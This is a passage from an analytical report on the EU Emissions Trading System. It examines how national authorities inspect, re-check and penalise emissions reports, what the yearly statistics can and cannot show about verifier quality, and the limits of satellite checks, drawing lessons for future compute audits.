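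Inspections were more common than in the second phase, when the Court of Auditors found that only one of the five countries it visited inspected plants for the EU ETS. In interviews by Larkin and colleagues, 14 authorities said they inspected plants for the EU ETS, and 14 said that inspectors covered the EU ETS on visits for other permits, such as waste or water permits. In three of the countries with combined visits, inspectors did not have to report their findings to the officials in charge of the EU ETS. Eleven countries inspected fewer than 20% of their plants each year, while some small countries said they would inspect all of them.

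These differences can matter more than the verifier's quality. Imagine the paper mill in two countries. In both, the mill omits a boiler that emits 15,000 tonnes a year, and an equally competent verifier misses the omission.

- In country A, the authority compares every report with the monitoring plan, earlier years and the data behind the mill's free allowances. Suppose this exposes the missing boiler 20% of the time. A trained inspector also visits every two years and has a 50% chance of noticing it.
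- In country B, the authority checks only 10% of reports, with the same 20% chance of success. Inspectors visit the mill about its waste permit and do not look at emissions for the EU ETS.

The chance of catching the error in any one year is about 40% in country A and 2% in country B. If the mill repeats the error for five years, the chance of catching it rises to over 90% in country A and about 10% in country B. These percentages are invented, but the practices resemble ones that authorities described in 2014.

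The example also shows why complaints about verifiers are a poor way to compare countries. Both verifiers made the same mistake, but probably only the one in country A will receive a complaint.

### Organisation, staffing and penalties

Fifteen countries, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway, had a single authority for the EU ETS, while Slovakia had 73, Austria 81, Germany up to 250 and Poland 275. An official in a local office might deal with only a few EU ETS plants alongside many other duties, and would have little chance to learn what a suspicious report looks like.

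Even so, Larkin and colleagues found no correlation between the number of authorities in a country and the quality or consistency of their work. Some countries with many authorities were highly consistent, for example because the authorities shared one IT system. Staffing seems to have mattered more. The interviews suggested that authorities with few staff were more likely to break the rules, and some had to choose which duties to neglect. In 26 countries, staff learned mainly on the job, and only seven countries gave them specialist training. These are the consultants' impressions from interviews, not measurements, but authorities had little reason to understate their training.

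Penalties varied even more. The table shows the fines that a few authorities gave for breaking the monitoring rules or departing from the monitoring plan. These fines are separate from the €100-per-tonne penalty for surrendering too few allowances.

| Country or region | Fine in 2014 |
| --- | --- |
| Hungary | €160 to €1,600 |
| Austria | Up to €7,000 |
| Spain | Up to €10,000 if total emissions were unaffected; €10,001 to €50,000 if they were affected |
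| Slovenia | €40,000 to €125,000 |
| Flanders (Belgium) | Up to €275,000 |

The offences do not match exactly, but the maximum fine in Flanders was about 170 times the maximum in Hungary. A fine of €1,600 might well cost an operator less than calibrating its meters properly. How much this mattered depends on how often authorities imposed the fines, which the list does not show.

Almost all the penalties on the list were for operators. The only one for verifiers was a Slovenian fine of €40,000 to €75,000 for continuing to verify reports without accreditation. Other countries may have had similar fines, because the list covers only what people mentioned to the consultants. But if the list is at all typical, a verifier that did poor work risked losing its accreditation and reputation much more than it risked a fine.

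### Why the differences persisted

Regulators had noticed many of these differences almost as soon as the system started. IMPEL, an informal network of European environmental authorities, brought EU ETS regulators together in March 2005 to compare their methods. In its report that December, the group identified verification as one of four areas that needed more work. Skinner, Bowyer and Anderson (2007), in *Options and Proposals for Consistency in the Implementation of the EU Emissions*, followed up with a questionnaire that regulators completed in the summer of 2006 and two workshops in Budapest. Their study has the same weakness as the later review, because they relied on regulators' accounts of their own systems and did not survey verifiers.

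In the 2006 questionnaire, regulators were fairly happy with the first year. Most verified reports arrived on time, and verifiers refused to approve only a few. But the first round also led many operators to apply for changes to their permits, partly because verifiers had found extra emission sources or seen that an operator's methods differed from its plan. Regulators interviewed in 2014 reported much the same. Both sources suggest that verifiers find real omissions when new rules begin. They are weaker evidence on whether verifiers keep finding them in later years, when the plant is familiar and the previous year's file can be copied.

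Skinner and colleagues described three approaches to site visits. In some countries, the regulator and the verifier both visited and checked similar things. In others, both visited but divided the work between them. In the rest, only the verifier visited, so nobody would learn what it had missed. Regulators also defined inspections differently. Some counted only site visits, while others included checks made without one, so the numbers of inspections in different countries may not be comparable.

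The study recommended that regulators check verifiers' statements systematically, choose which ones to check by clear criteria, and tell verifiers those criteria in advance. Many authorities were slow to follow this good advice. The Court of Auditors found no such checks for 2008–12 in the seven countries it examined, and nine countries still had no formal review procedure in 2014.

Progress has been slow partly because many regulators did not want complete harmonisation. When the EU ETS was less than two years old, they told Skinner and colleagues that a common system would have been desirable at the start, but that each country had now built its own and it was better to bring these closer together. The common rules of 2013 overrode some of these national practices but left the review of reports and the inspection of plants largely to each country. If several governments plan to rely on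 compute audits, agreeing on common procedures would probably be much easier before the first audit than after it.

There is a reasonable case for some variation between countries. In 2006, the share of installations that emitted less than 25,000 tonnes a year ranged from 20% in the Czech Republic to 85% in Sweden. An authority with mostly small plants can justify checking many of them lightly. Larkin and colleagues similarly recommended that authorities with few staff check a well-chosen sample of reports thoroughly instead of skimming them all. Differences between plants can justify different levels of checking, but they don't justify having no procedure or giving similar plants in different countries very different scrutiny.

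### Evidence since 2015

The Commission does not appear to have published a fifth review of this kind, so there is no direct way to tell whether the problems of 2014 arose mostly because the rules were new. *Evaluation of the EU ETS Directive* (Fallmann, Heller and colleagues, 2015), a broader study for the Commission, also covered monitoring and verification. However, it relied mainly on existing research and used nothing published after March 2015, so it is not a second independent assessment of how verifiers worked under the new rules.

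The European Environment Agency's *Application of the European Union Emissions Trading Directive* (2017) is more recent but gives less direct evidence about verifiers' work, because it draws on countries' reports to the Commission. The agency found that the information from 2016 was more complete and of higher quality than before. It also considered the fall in complaints against verifiers a satisfactory improvement, but listed verification among eight areas where countries could still do better.

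Complaints might have fallen because verifiers had learned the new rules, which would fit with 2014 having been an unusually difficult year. They might also have fallen because authorities were checking reports less carefully or had decided that complaining was not worth the effort. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many reports each authority reviewed, and how thoroughly.

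The Commission still covers verification, national authorities and compliance in its carbon market report (most recently European Commission, 2025). Much of this information comes from a questionnaire that countries fill in each year. The Commission revised the questionnaire in 2025, and said this was partly because experience had shown that the answers needed to be more coherent.

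## What the yearly national statistics can and cannot show

The countries' yearly answers to the Commission are the main source of regular figures on verification across the whole EU ETS. The newest carbon market report, COM(2026) 596, covers 2025 and is dated 9 November 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Mercado europeo del carbono en 2025* (2026), a notice from the European documentation centre at the University of Valencia. The 2024 figures come from the previous report (December 2025) and its annex, the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025).

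### How the figures are made

Under Article 21 of the ETS Directive, each country has until 30 June to answer the questionnaire about the previous year. The Commission set the questions in a 2014 decision. They cover, among other things, how authorities coordinate their work, how operators monitor emissions, who verifies the reports, what the authorities check and which penalties they impose. Much of the material comes from reports that operators and verifiers send to the authorities, but the answers about checks and inspections are the countries' own accounts of what their authorities did.

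For 2013 to 2015, the European Environment Agency turned the answers into a yearly summary for the Commission. A consortium of research institutes working for the agency asked countries to confirm or correct their data, usually when a figure had changed a lot since the year before. These queries can catch a misplaced decimal point, but they are much less likely to catch a country that lists zero rejected reports every year, because that figure doesn't change.

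The agency also calculated what share of the 66 compulsory questions each country had answered. The average in 2016 was 99%, and the lowest was France's 91%. These figures don't show whether the answers were correct.

More countries answered on time after the first year. The European Environment Agency's *Application of the EU Emissions Trading Directive* (2016) records that 19 of the 31 countries met the June deadline in 2014 and 25 met it in 2015. In 2016, 25 countries again met it. Italy was the last to answer in both 2015 and 2016, in September. Cyprus had still not sent its answers for 2024 by 27 October 2025, so the European Commission used the country's figures from the previous year.

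A missing answer from a large country can distort a trend. For example, the agency reported that updates to operators' permits fell by 39%, from 4,434 in 2013 to 2,695 in 2014. But France had not answered that question for 2014, so some of the fall may be due to missing French data.

### What changed between 2013 and 2024

The most relevant figures are the agency's counts of problems that verifiers listed as unresolved when they signed their reports.

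| Unresolved problems in verification reports | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstatements too small to be material | 685 | 396 | 165 |
| Non-conformities with the monitoring plan | 1,721 | 983 | 1,165 |
| Breaches of the monitoring regulation | 1,161 | 677 | 794 |
| Recommendations for improvement | 2,784 | 1,958 | 2,119 |
| Total | 6,351 | 4,014 | 4,243 |
| Installations in the EU ETS | 11,384 | 11,187 | 10,944 |

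The total fell by 37% in the second year of the new rules and then rose by 6%. The fall fits the earlier pattern, in which verifiers reported many findings when new rules began, but it does not show whether operators fixed the problems or verifiers stopped looking for them.

The agency is also unclear about what it counted. Its table is supposed to show the number of issues, but elsewhere the agency describes the same 6% rise as a rise in the number of installations with issues. A plant with three kinds of problem may therefore be counted three times, so readers cannot work out what share of plants had a problem. Unfortunately, the Commission's annex for 2024 has no equivalent of this count, which is the figure closest to what verifiers found.

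The number of verified reports that authorities rejected is easier to follow. They rejected 25 for non-compliance in 2014 (about 0.2% of installations), 55 in 2015 (about 0.5%) and 14 in 2024 (about 0.2%). In 2024 they rejected another 23 for other reasons, for a total of 37 (0.4%). France accounted for 30 of those 37, and with numbers this small, one country can create or remove a trend.

According to the figures for 2024, authorities made their own estimates of emissions for 62 installations, which the European Commission put at about 0.55% of all installations. The annex gives a total of 8,704 installations, which would make the share 0.7%. The Commission's percentage may be based on an old total, because it implies about 11,300 installations, close to the number in 2013 and 2014. Only 33 of the 87 estimates for the 62 installations were for emissions in 2024, and the rest were for earlier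 years, so about 0.4% of all installations had an estimate for 2024 itself.

Estimates and rejections do not match up well. Authorities in 12 countries estimated emissions for installations, but only four countries reported rejecting any installation's report. No country reported rejecting an airline's report, yet three countries made estimates for 17 airline operators. Many of these operators probably sent no verified report by the deadline, which was the most common reason for estimates in 2014. For others, the authority may have refused to use the report but not recorded a rejection.

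The Commission's headline figure is that operators responsible for over 99% of emissions from power, industry and aviation met their obligations on time in the 2024 cycle. Large plants account for most of those emissions, so the figure is a poor measure of compliance among small ones. One percent of the year's emissions was about 11 million tonnes, so around 1,000 plants emitting 10,000 tonnes each could have missed a deadline and the share would still have been above 99%.

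### Differences between countries

In 2024, nearly every country that answered checked all its installations' reports for completeness and internal consistency. Belgium checked only 37% and Ireland 95%. The European Commission's figures for some of the countries show that the share of reports checked varies much more for more demanding checks.

| Country | Reports compared with the monitoring plan | Reports analysed in detail | Reports rejected | Inspected plants |
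| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 5% | 5% | None listed | Yes |
| Belgium | 7% | 10% | 1 | Not listed |
| Austria | 20% | 20% | None listed | Yes |
| Germany | 100% | 27% | None listed | Not listed |
| France | 100% | 30% | 30 | Yes |
| Finland | 100% | 100% | None listed | Not listed |
| Netherlands | 100% | 100% | None listed | Yes |
| Poland | 100% | 100% | 3 | Yes |
| Italy | No figure | No figure | None listed | Not listed |

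Ranking authorities by any one of these columns would be a mistake. Sweden analysed only 5% of reports in detail, but it compared every report with other sources of data. Poland analysed every report in detail but made that comparison for only 20% of them. The Commission's annex also does not define a detailed analysis, so one official may spend a day on it and another 20 minutes.

Some of the largest gaps are in the countries' answers. Italy did not say what kinds of checks it made on installations' reports. The Commission wrote that all the other relevant authorities checked these reports for completeness, but its annex has no percentages for Spain or Romania either. A blank could mean that a country made no checks, did not count them or overlooked the question.

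France's 30 rejections stand out because it analysed only 30% of its reports in detail. Of the 14 countries that said they analysed all of theirs, 12 listed no rejections. Their verifiers may have done excellent work, but their officials may also have missed errors, or asked operators to correct them without formally rejecting the reports. Errors corrected this way may never appear in the statistics. If French authorities are more likely than others to reject a report formally, the 30 rejections are not evidence that French verifiers are worse.

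Eighteen countries inspected plants in 2024, one fewer than in 2023. It is hard to tell whether this is progress since 2014, because the new figures do not separate EU ETS inspections from visits for other permits. The annex also lists only which countries inspected plants, so a country that visited one plant counts the same as one that visited them all. Five countries inspected airlines, up from three.

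The figures on verifiers' own visits are more useful, because they count individual plants. The European Environment Agency reports that in 2015, authorities in five countries let verifiers skip the visit at 107 installations emitting more than 25,000 tonnes a year, up from 43 the year before. Fifteen countries waived visits to low-emission plants. Sweden waived them at 217 such plants, or 33% of its total, and Denmark at 40%. Skipping a visit may reduce accuracy only slightly at the simplest of these plants, but the risk is greater where the authority does not inspect either.

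Replacing visits with video calls was much rarer. Authorities approved virtual visits for 27 installations and 46 airlines in 2024, across 12 countries.

### The 0.2% figure

One figure in circulation, of uncertain origin, is that authorities found errors in 0.2% of verified reports in 2013 and 2014. The closest official match is the agency's count of 25 rejected reports in 2014, which is 0.22% of that year's 11,187 installations, but this could be a coincidence. If the figure does come from there, it covers only 2014 and is the share of reports that authorities rejected, not the share in which they found errors. It would also be a share of all installations, including any whose reports nobody re-checked.

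Even if the figure is right, it does not mean that only 0.2% of verified reports were wrong. Suppose that *r* is the share of verified reports that are wrong, *c* is the share that authorities re-check, and *d* is the chance that a re-check finds the error. The share of all reports in which authorities find an error, *f*, is then:

f = r × c × d

The statistics give a rough value for *f*, while the quality of verification depends on *r*. Rearranging the formula gives r = f ÷ (c × d). The table assumes that *f* is 0.2% and that authorities re-check 80% of reports. The values of *d* are illustrative, because neither the agency nor the Commission gives a figure for it.

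| Chance that a re-check finds the error (*d*) | Share of verified reports that are wrong (*r*) | Wrong reports among 11,187 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.3% | About 30 |
| 50% | 0.5% | About 60 |
| 10% | 2.5% | About 280 |
| 1% | 25% | About 2,800 |

The official figure of 0.2% is therefore compatible with a system in which almost every verified report is right and with one in which a quarter are wrong. A quarter seems very unlikely, because inspectors so rarely described finding anything serious, but the possibility that 2.5% of reports are wrong is harder to dismiss.

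The chance of finding an error also depends on what kind of error it is. Suppose 0.25% of reports contain an arithmetic error, which re-checks always find, and another 3% leave out an emissions source, which re-checks never find. If authorities re-checked 80% of reports, they would find errors in 0.2% of all reports. They would find the same 0.2% if no report left out a source. The official figure could therefore stay the same for years while omitted sources, the more serious error, became much more common or much rarer.

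For the same reason, we can learn little from the share of reports that authorities re-check unless we know how they check them. If they only look for blank fields, *c* can be 100% while *d* is close to zero. A detailed analysis should have a much higher *d*, but in 2024 several large countries analysed only a minority of reports in detail.

The formula assumes that a wrong report is as likely to be re-checked as a right one. In practice, a sensible authority picks the reports that look riskiest, and the formula then overstates the share that are wrong. The overstatement is small if authorities re-check 80% of reports. With *d* at 10%, the estimate would fall from 2.5% to 2% even if every wrong report were among those re-checked. In a country like Sweden, which analysed 5% of reports in detail, the formula could overstate the share by a factor of up to 20. The formula also assumes that authorities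 never mistake a correct report for a wrong one.

An authority could estimate *d* by having two teams check the same reports without seeing each other's results. Suppose the first team finds 20 wrong reports, the second finds 15, and five are on both lists. The first team has found five of the second team's 15, so its chance of finding an error is about one in three, and there are probably about 60 wrong reports in all. This method would miss errors that neither team could see, such as a boiler missing from all the documents, so at least one team should visit the plants. This would cost more than a questionnaire, but a few hundred reports might be enough for a useful estimate.

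### Why more reported problems can be good news

A country where verifiers report many problems may have careless operators or good verifiers. Suppose two countries have 1,000 plants each. In country A, 300 plants depart from their monitoring plans and verifiers notice 40% of the cases. In country B, only 150 plants do so and verifiers notice 80%. Both countries report 120 non-conformities, although A has twice as many. If A's verifiers became as good as B's, its count would double to 240 and it would look worse than B.

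Operators affect the count too. If country A's operators then fixed half of those 240 problems before the verifiers signed, the count would fall back to 120, even though both operators and verifiers had improved. Asking verifiers how many problems operators had corrected would reveal this improvement, but a high count could still come from either good verifiers or careless operators.

The fall in small misstatements from 685 to 165 in two years is ambiguous in the same way. Operators may have corrected more of them before the verifiers signed, or verifiers may have found fewer or put some in another category.

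The European Environment Agency took the rise in reported issues and rejections in 2015 as some evidence that verification was improving, because verifiers and authorities might have been looking at reports in more detail. That could be right, but the agency also welcomed that year's fall in complaints about verifiers. If it counts both a rise in one kind of problem and a fall in another as good signs, it is hard to see what result it would have taken as a sign that verification was getting worse.

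The agency was more careful elsewhere in the publication. It wrote that the small number of rejected reports could reflect good compliance or authorities' "limited appreciation of verification requirements", and guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. It concluded that the verification framework seemed to be in place, but that the data were not enough to say firmly how well it worked in practice. This is the right conclusion, and the 2024 figures give little reason to change it.

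The statistics are better at showing which countries to examine more closely. A researcher could ask the French authorities why they rejected 30 reports, and ask officials in a country that analysed every report and rejected none to show what they corrected informally.

### Verifier numbers, shipping and imports

In 2024, accreditation bodies in 23 countries reported 94 accredited verifiers for installations, 17 of them in Germany. In 2015, the agency had counted 129 accredited for the simplest kind of fuel burning alone. Part of the fall comes from Britain's departure from the EU ETS, and the number of installations also fell by about a fifth. But the 2024 list omits Italy, where verifiers must have checked plants' reports, so the real total is probably higher than 94.

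Twenty-five countries also reported foreign verifiers active at their installations, from one in several countries to eight in Sweden. The national counts add up to 58, but a firm that works in three countries is probably counted three times. There is therefore no reliable figure for the number of firms an operator can choose from, and that number affects how easily the operator could replace a strict verifier.

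In 2024, the year shipping joined the system, 3,313 shipping companies submitted company reports covering 13,627 ships, and 22 accredited verifiers were active in the sector, according to the European Commission. This averages about 150 companies and 620 ships per verifier. The workload may be manageable, because shipping companies calculate all their emissions instead of measuring them directly, and they have had to report emissions and provide verification reports under a separate EU law since 2018. But the Commission does not report how many hours verifiers spend on each ship or company.

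The Commission considers shipping verifiers' compliance high and notes that no accreditation body suspended a shipping verifier. It gives no count of misstatements, rejected reports or inspections for shipping, so there is even less evidence about the quality of verification for shipping than for installations. By the deadline, shipping companies had surrendered over 99% of the allowances they owed, but the same verified reports determined how many they owed.

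The first year was also an easy test of verification in shipping, because companies had less to gain from exploiting any weakness in it than they will in later years. They had to surrender allowances for only 40% of their 2024 emissions, and the share rises to 70% for 2025 and 100% after that. Hiding 1,000 tonnes of emissions that count in full would have saved a company 400 allowances in the first year, but will save it 1,000 once the transition ends.

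The EU's carbon border levy requires a verifier when importers rely on actual emissions values. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) sets the rules for accrediting and overseeing those verifiers.

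## What re-checks of verified reports found

Re-checks are later examinations of reports that a verifier has already approved. They can show what was wrong with a report, while national statistics only count the reports that authorities rejected. National authorities re-check reports at their desks and by visiting plants, and outsiders compare reported emissions with satellite data or other statistics. Some of the most useful evidence comes from the Dutch Emissions Authority (NEa), including one detailed case of how a verifier can miss a large error.

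### A missing factor of 24

In its report for 2013, a large Dutch plant had to include the CO2 from its flares, which burn off surplus gas. The operator took the flares' average hourly emissions and forgot to multiply by 24, so it reported one hour's emissions for each day. It reported a total of 1,944,366 tonnes instead of 1,994,474. The verifier approved the report, even though the missing 50,108 tonnes were 2.5% of the plant's emissions, above the 2% materiality threshold for the largest installations.

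The operator later contested its fine before the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, which ruled in 2018. The operator argued that the verifier had decided the flares did not need checking. The flares emitted about 52,300 tonnes, but the report showed only about 2,200, or 0.1% of the plant's total. A verifier that concentrates on the largest figures would probably skip such a small one, so the mistake made the flares look too minor to check.

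The operator's own controls had also failed. It had to move its data into a new reporting format at short notice and skipped its usual extra check. In July 2014, while assessing the plant's new monitoring plan, NEa asked about an odd-looking emission factor in the report. The operator said it had already found the error in its own re-check, and NEa accepted that the operator would soon have reported it anyway.

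This is a single case, and most errors never reach a court. But finding this error required no special technique. If the plant flared about as much gas in 2012 as in 2013, a comparison of the two years would have shown reported flare emissions falling by 96%. The operator said the new format had made this comparison impossible, but a verifier could have asked for the old figure.

### The Dutch totals

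*Toezicht en handhaving van klimaatnormen* (de Vries, van den Assum and colleagues, 2025), a study for two Dutch ministries, examines how the Netherlands enforces its climate rules. It is based on documents and interviews with the enforcing bodies. The Dutch Emissions Authority (NEa) supervises about 330 companies in industry and power generation. It checks their emissions reports and makes about 60 inspection visits a year, choosing the plants by risk.

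The errors NEa finds add up to roughly 20,000 tonnes, or about 0.03% of the roughly 60 million tonnes the companies emit each year. Some errors understated emissions, and others led operators to surrender too many allowances. NEa issues fewer than five fines a year. De Vries and colleagues took the small tonnage and the few fines as signs of high compliance, but noted that nobody knows the actual compliance rate.

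Under the materiality rules, every report could understate emissions by just under 2% without any verifier having approved a material misstatement. About 1.2 million tonnes would then be missing, 60 times the total that NEa finds. So either the reports are much more accurate than the rules require, or NEa's checks miss most of the small errors.

The flare error alone was two and a half times this total. A few big mistakes can therefore outweigh all the small ones, and several years without a big mistake don't show that such mistakes have stopped.

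Some of the 20,000 tonnes may come from small errors that verifiers had listed in their reports, because NEa can correct those too. The study does not separate these errors from the ones that verifiers overlooked. It also does not report how much was overstated and how much understated, or whether one was subtracted from the other.

If all 20,000 tonnes came from the 60 inspections and the other 270 companies made errors of the same average size, the total, including errors that NEa did not find, would be 110,000 tonnes, or just under 0.2% of emissions. This rough guess could be too high, because NEa concentrates on larger and riskier plants, or too low, because an inspection normally lasts one day and inspectors will not find everything.

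When NEa finds an error, it can correct the reported figure itself, order the operator to fix the problem or pay a penalty, or impose a fine, according to NEa's *Afsluiting Emissiehandelsjaar 2023* (2024). In *Jaarafsluiting 2024* (2025), a presentation for operators, NEa reported that its corrections to emissions figures were getting smaller. This fits what NEa told de Vries and colleagues, that large errors had become less common as companies got used to the system. But the presentation gives no tonnages, and smaller corrections could also mean that NEa was finding less.

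### Weak controls behind the errors

The same presentation describes violations that inspectors often find. Some operators had not analysed where errors could enter their data, or had no second person checking the figures. Others skipped their internal audits or ignored the results. Some had changed how they measured emissions without updating the monitoring plan, and some had not acted on their verifier's comments. The Court of Auditors had seen signs of this last problem in 2008–12.

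When NEa asked operators what controls they had against errors, some named the verifier, which is a violation. This matters particularly for the quality of verification because verifiers test less where an operator's own controls look strong, so a figure can go unexamined by both operator and verifier. Something similar happened with the flares, which the operator did not double-check and the verifier apparently left out of its sample.

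NEa has also examined verifiers directly. In 2009 it reviewed files at every verifier accredited for the work in the Netherlands (NEa, *Jaarverslag 2009*, 2010). It looked at their risk analyses, their checks of operators' systems and data, and the letters in which they told operators about problems. This was a good way to find weak verifiers, because NEa could compare them all on the same points. The annual report does not include the results, which NEa planned to discuss with the verifiers in early 2010.

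### Emissions that never enter a report

Companies can also save money by staying out of the EU ETS, and re-checks of verified reports will not reveal this. In May 2026, NEa's *Stand van de Uitvoering 2025/2026* (2026) described compliance in industry, power generation and aviation as mostly good and deliberate violations as rare. But it also reported that installations increasingly tend to use grey areas in the rules to avoid taking part or to limit their costs.

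The size threshold is one example. A plant that burns fuel falls under the EU ETS if its units have a combined capacity above 20 megawatts, but units below 3 megawatts do not count. A company with eight boilers of 2.9 megawatts each has 23.2 megawatts of capacity and can still stay out of the system. NEa withdrew 47 permits between 2021 and 2023, and de Vries and colleagues attribute a considerable share of the withdrawals to companies switching to smaller units. Switching is legal, and the companies involved, for example in greenhouse farming, were mostly close to the threshold already.

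A few other companies may belong in the system without NEa knowing about them. As an illustration, the study assumes that about three such companies together emit 0.5% of the emissions covered by the system, or roughly 300,000 tonnes. That is 15 times the errors NEa finds in reports. The number is a guess, but it suggests that checking who has to report could matter more than re-checking the reports.

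### Random and risk-based re-checks

NEa chooses all its inspections by risk. This is sensible if the aim is to find as many errors as possible with 60 visits, but the results cannot show how common errors are among all plants. If inspectors find problems at 20% of the riskiest plants, the share among the rest could be 2% or 15%. De Vries and colleagues therefore recommended adding random inspections, which would also show whether the plants that NEa considers risky really have more errors.

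If NEa inspected 60 of the 330 companies at random in a year and found no material errors, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of reports were materially wrong. This assumes inspectors find every material error at the plants they visit, which is optimistic.

To combine both methods, the European Commission's *EU ETS Inspections* (2018) recommends ranking plants by risk, visiting the riskiest more often, and picking plants at random within each risk group. Its example is a country with 150 installations and enough money for 40 inspections a year. The last column of the table adds invented results.

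| Risk group | Installations | How often inspectors visit | Inspections a year | Inspections that find an error (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 20 | Every 2 years | 10 | 3 |
| Medium | 60 | Every 4 years | 15 | 3 |
| Low | 70 | Every 8 years | 8–9 | 0 |
| Targeted visits | – | When needed | 6–7 | Left out |

If inspectors make nine visits to low-risk plants, they find errors at six of the 34 plants they visit, or 18%. This overstates the error rate across all 150 plants, because inspectors visit a larger share of the high-risk plants. To correct for this, the authority can apply each group's error rate to all the plants in that group. That gives an estimated six plants with errors in the high-risk group (30% of 20), 12 in the medium-risk group (20% of 60) and none in the low-risk group, for a total of 18 plants, or 12%.

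The estimate is uncertain, because nine visits to low-risk plants could easily miss a problem that affects 10% of them. It would improve each year as inspectors covered more plants. The authority must leave out targeted visits, which it makes because it already suspects a problem. Any country that follows the Commission's example could estimate an error rate at almost no extra cost, as long as it records which visits were random and publishes the results by risk group.

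The Commission also gives authorities a spreadsheet for ranking plants. Plants score higher if they have features that make mistakes more likely, such as many different fuels or materials that need laboratory analysis. The score also reflects past problems with the operator or the verifier. Authorities can leave the size of a plant's emissions out of the ranking. The flares show the weakness of relying on size, since a source whose emissions are understated looks less important than it is.

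### What a desk check can catch

Most re-checks start with software. For example, when Dutch operators upload their production reports, the portal runs some administrative checks. Software can easily catch blank fields, wrong units and sudden jumps between years. It is much less useful against an error that repeats every year, such as the paper mill's scale that always reads 3% too low.

Umweltbundesamt's *KI zur Verwaltungsautomatisierung und zur Erkennung krimineller Aktivitäten im Emissionshandel* (2026) examines how far AI could help the German emissions trading authority, DEHSt, with tasks such as checking emissions reports. German officials analysed only a minority of reports in detail in 2024, so faster reading would help, but it would not reveal an emissions source missing from all the documents.

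An authority can also compare emissions with the production data that operators submit to receive free allowances. Suppose the paper mill makes 250,000 tonnes of paper and emits 200,000 tonnes of CO2, or 0.8 tonnes per tonne of paper. If it makes the same amount of paper the next year but reports only 185,000 tonnes of CO2, the ratio falls to 0.74. The mill may have become more efficient or left a boiler out of its report, so an official would have to ask which. If the mill has always left out the boiler, the ratio won't change and the comparison won't give officials a reason to ask.

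Fuel suppliers' records are more independent. NEa's inspectors check gas invoices by hand at the plant, which takes a relatively large part of a one-day visit. In 2025 NEa had no legal right to delivery data from the suppliers, although the government was preparing to change the law so that NEa could receive data from grid operators. Nearly 60% of the companies depend on natural gas for more than 95% of their fuel. They are mostly small and inspectors seldom visit them, but NEa could check many of them remotely once it had the data.

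The separate trading system for fuels used in buildings and road transport has a similar check. Gas suppliers in that system report how much they deliver, and Staatscourant (2024), the Dutch government gazette, explains that NEa needs information obtained independently of the suppliers and can get it from the grid operators. Plants in the main EU ETS must now also list their fuel suppliers and the quantities they bought, and verifiers check these lists starting with the 2025 reporting year. The lists are meant to avoid charging twice for the same fuel, but they could also help authorities find fuel that a plant left out of its report.

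Delivery data can reveal gas missing from a report, but not errors in the figures for the carbon content of coal or the CO2 that cement kilns release from limestone. They also may not reveal a faulty gas meter if the supplier and the plant both rely on it.

### What inspectors do at a plant

The Commission's guidance distinguishes inspections to approve a monitoring plan, routine visits, visits in response to a specific concern, and visits to estimate emissions when there is no acceptable verified report. On a routine visit, the inspector might follow one major fuel through the whole plant. At the paper mill, the inspector would look at the coal scale and its calibration certificate, watch a worker take a sample, visit the laboratory, and compare the year's data with the figure in the annual report.

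This is a good way to find an uncalibrated scale or a spreadsheet that uses the wrong factor. The compulsory tour of the plant can also reveal a missing boiler. But the European Commission accepts that inspectors usually can't check everything in the time available. On routine visits, they mostly avoid data that they know the verifier has already checked. The guidance mentions taking meter readings, ordering calibrations and analysing fuel samples mainly for visits to estimate emissions, so a routine inspection may not remeasure anything.

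It also advises authorities to consider who the verifier is when they choose plants to inspect. The Commission acknowledges a remaining risk of lenient opinions or superficial work, for example when the verifier's fee is unrealistically low. It says an authority that doubts a verifier should include some of that verifier's clients in its inspection plan. This is good advice, but an authority that never re-checks the clients of apparently good verifiers will find it hard to learn which of those verifiers are reliable.

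| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it often misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Blank fields, wrong units, sudden changes | Errors that repeat every year |
| Comparison with production data | Emissions that don't fit the plant's output | A source that the operator has always left out |
| Comparison with fuel deliveries | Fuel missing from the report | Wrong carbon content, emissions from raw materials |
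| Site inspection | Missing boilers, wrong or uncalibrated meters | Errors in data the inspector does not sample |

### Satellites

Satellites could in principle check reported emissions without relying on the operator's records. They work best for very large power stations, such as the coal plant at Bełchatów in Poland, because a larger plume of CO2 is easier to distinguish from the CO2 already in the air. But two practical problems limit their use in assessing verifiers.

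One limitation is that satellites observe each plant infrequently. NASA's OCO-2 and OCO-3 instruments, which measure the average concentration of CO2 in the column of air below them, have a 16-day revisit cycle, according to *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data* (2025), which uses their data for 71 power plant locations. That allows about 23 observations of a plant per year, and clouds will make some of them unusable.

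Suppose researchers get 10 usable observations of a plant in a year. Each measurement is typically off by 20%, and the plant's output at that moment typically differs from its yearly average by 30%. A single observation therefore typically misses the yearly average by about 36% (√(20² + 30²)). Averaging all 10 reduces the typical error to about 11% (36% ÷ √10), which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±22%.

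At a plant that emits 20 million tonnes a year, the margin of error is more than 4 million tonnes. With all 23 observations, it would still be about 15%, or 3 million tonnes. Researchers could narrow it by using hourly data on the plant's electricity output, but then they would depend partly on the operator's figures again. More observations would not reduce errors that affect every measurement in the same direction. My percentages are illustrative, but a method like this would have to become several times more precise to detect an error at the 2% materiality threshold.

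The other problem is that some satellite estimates depend on the figures they might be used to check. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) describes a global database that estimates power plants' emissions from the visible water vapour they release. Its models estimate a plant's electricity generation from the size of the plume, then multiply it by an emission factor for that plant. The models are trained on generation data reported by plants in the United States, Europe and Australia.

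This could expose a plant that ran much more than it reported. But if the plant understated the carbon content of its coal, the plume would look the same. Where satellites cannot detect a plume, the database assumes that the plant ran as much as the average for its country and fuel, so its estimate cannot be used to check that plant's own report.

A product from the company Kayrros shows the circularity more clearly. *Carbon Monitor Europe, near-real-time daily CO2 emissions for 27 EU countries* (2022) compares its own estimates with those of Kayrros, whose power-sector figures combine national electricity production with emission factors based on the EU ETS register. If every coal plant in a country understated its emissions by 10%, the emission factor would also be about 10% too low, and the Kayrros estimate would still match the verified total. Agreement between the estimate and the verified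 total is therefore not evidence that verifiers did their job.

### Inventories, pollutant registers and statistical tests

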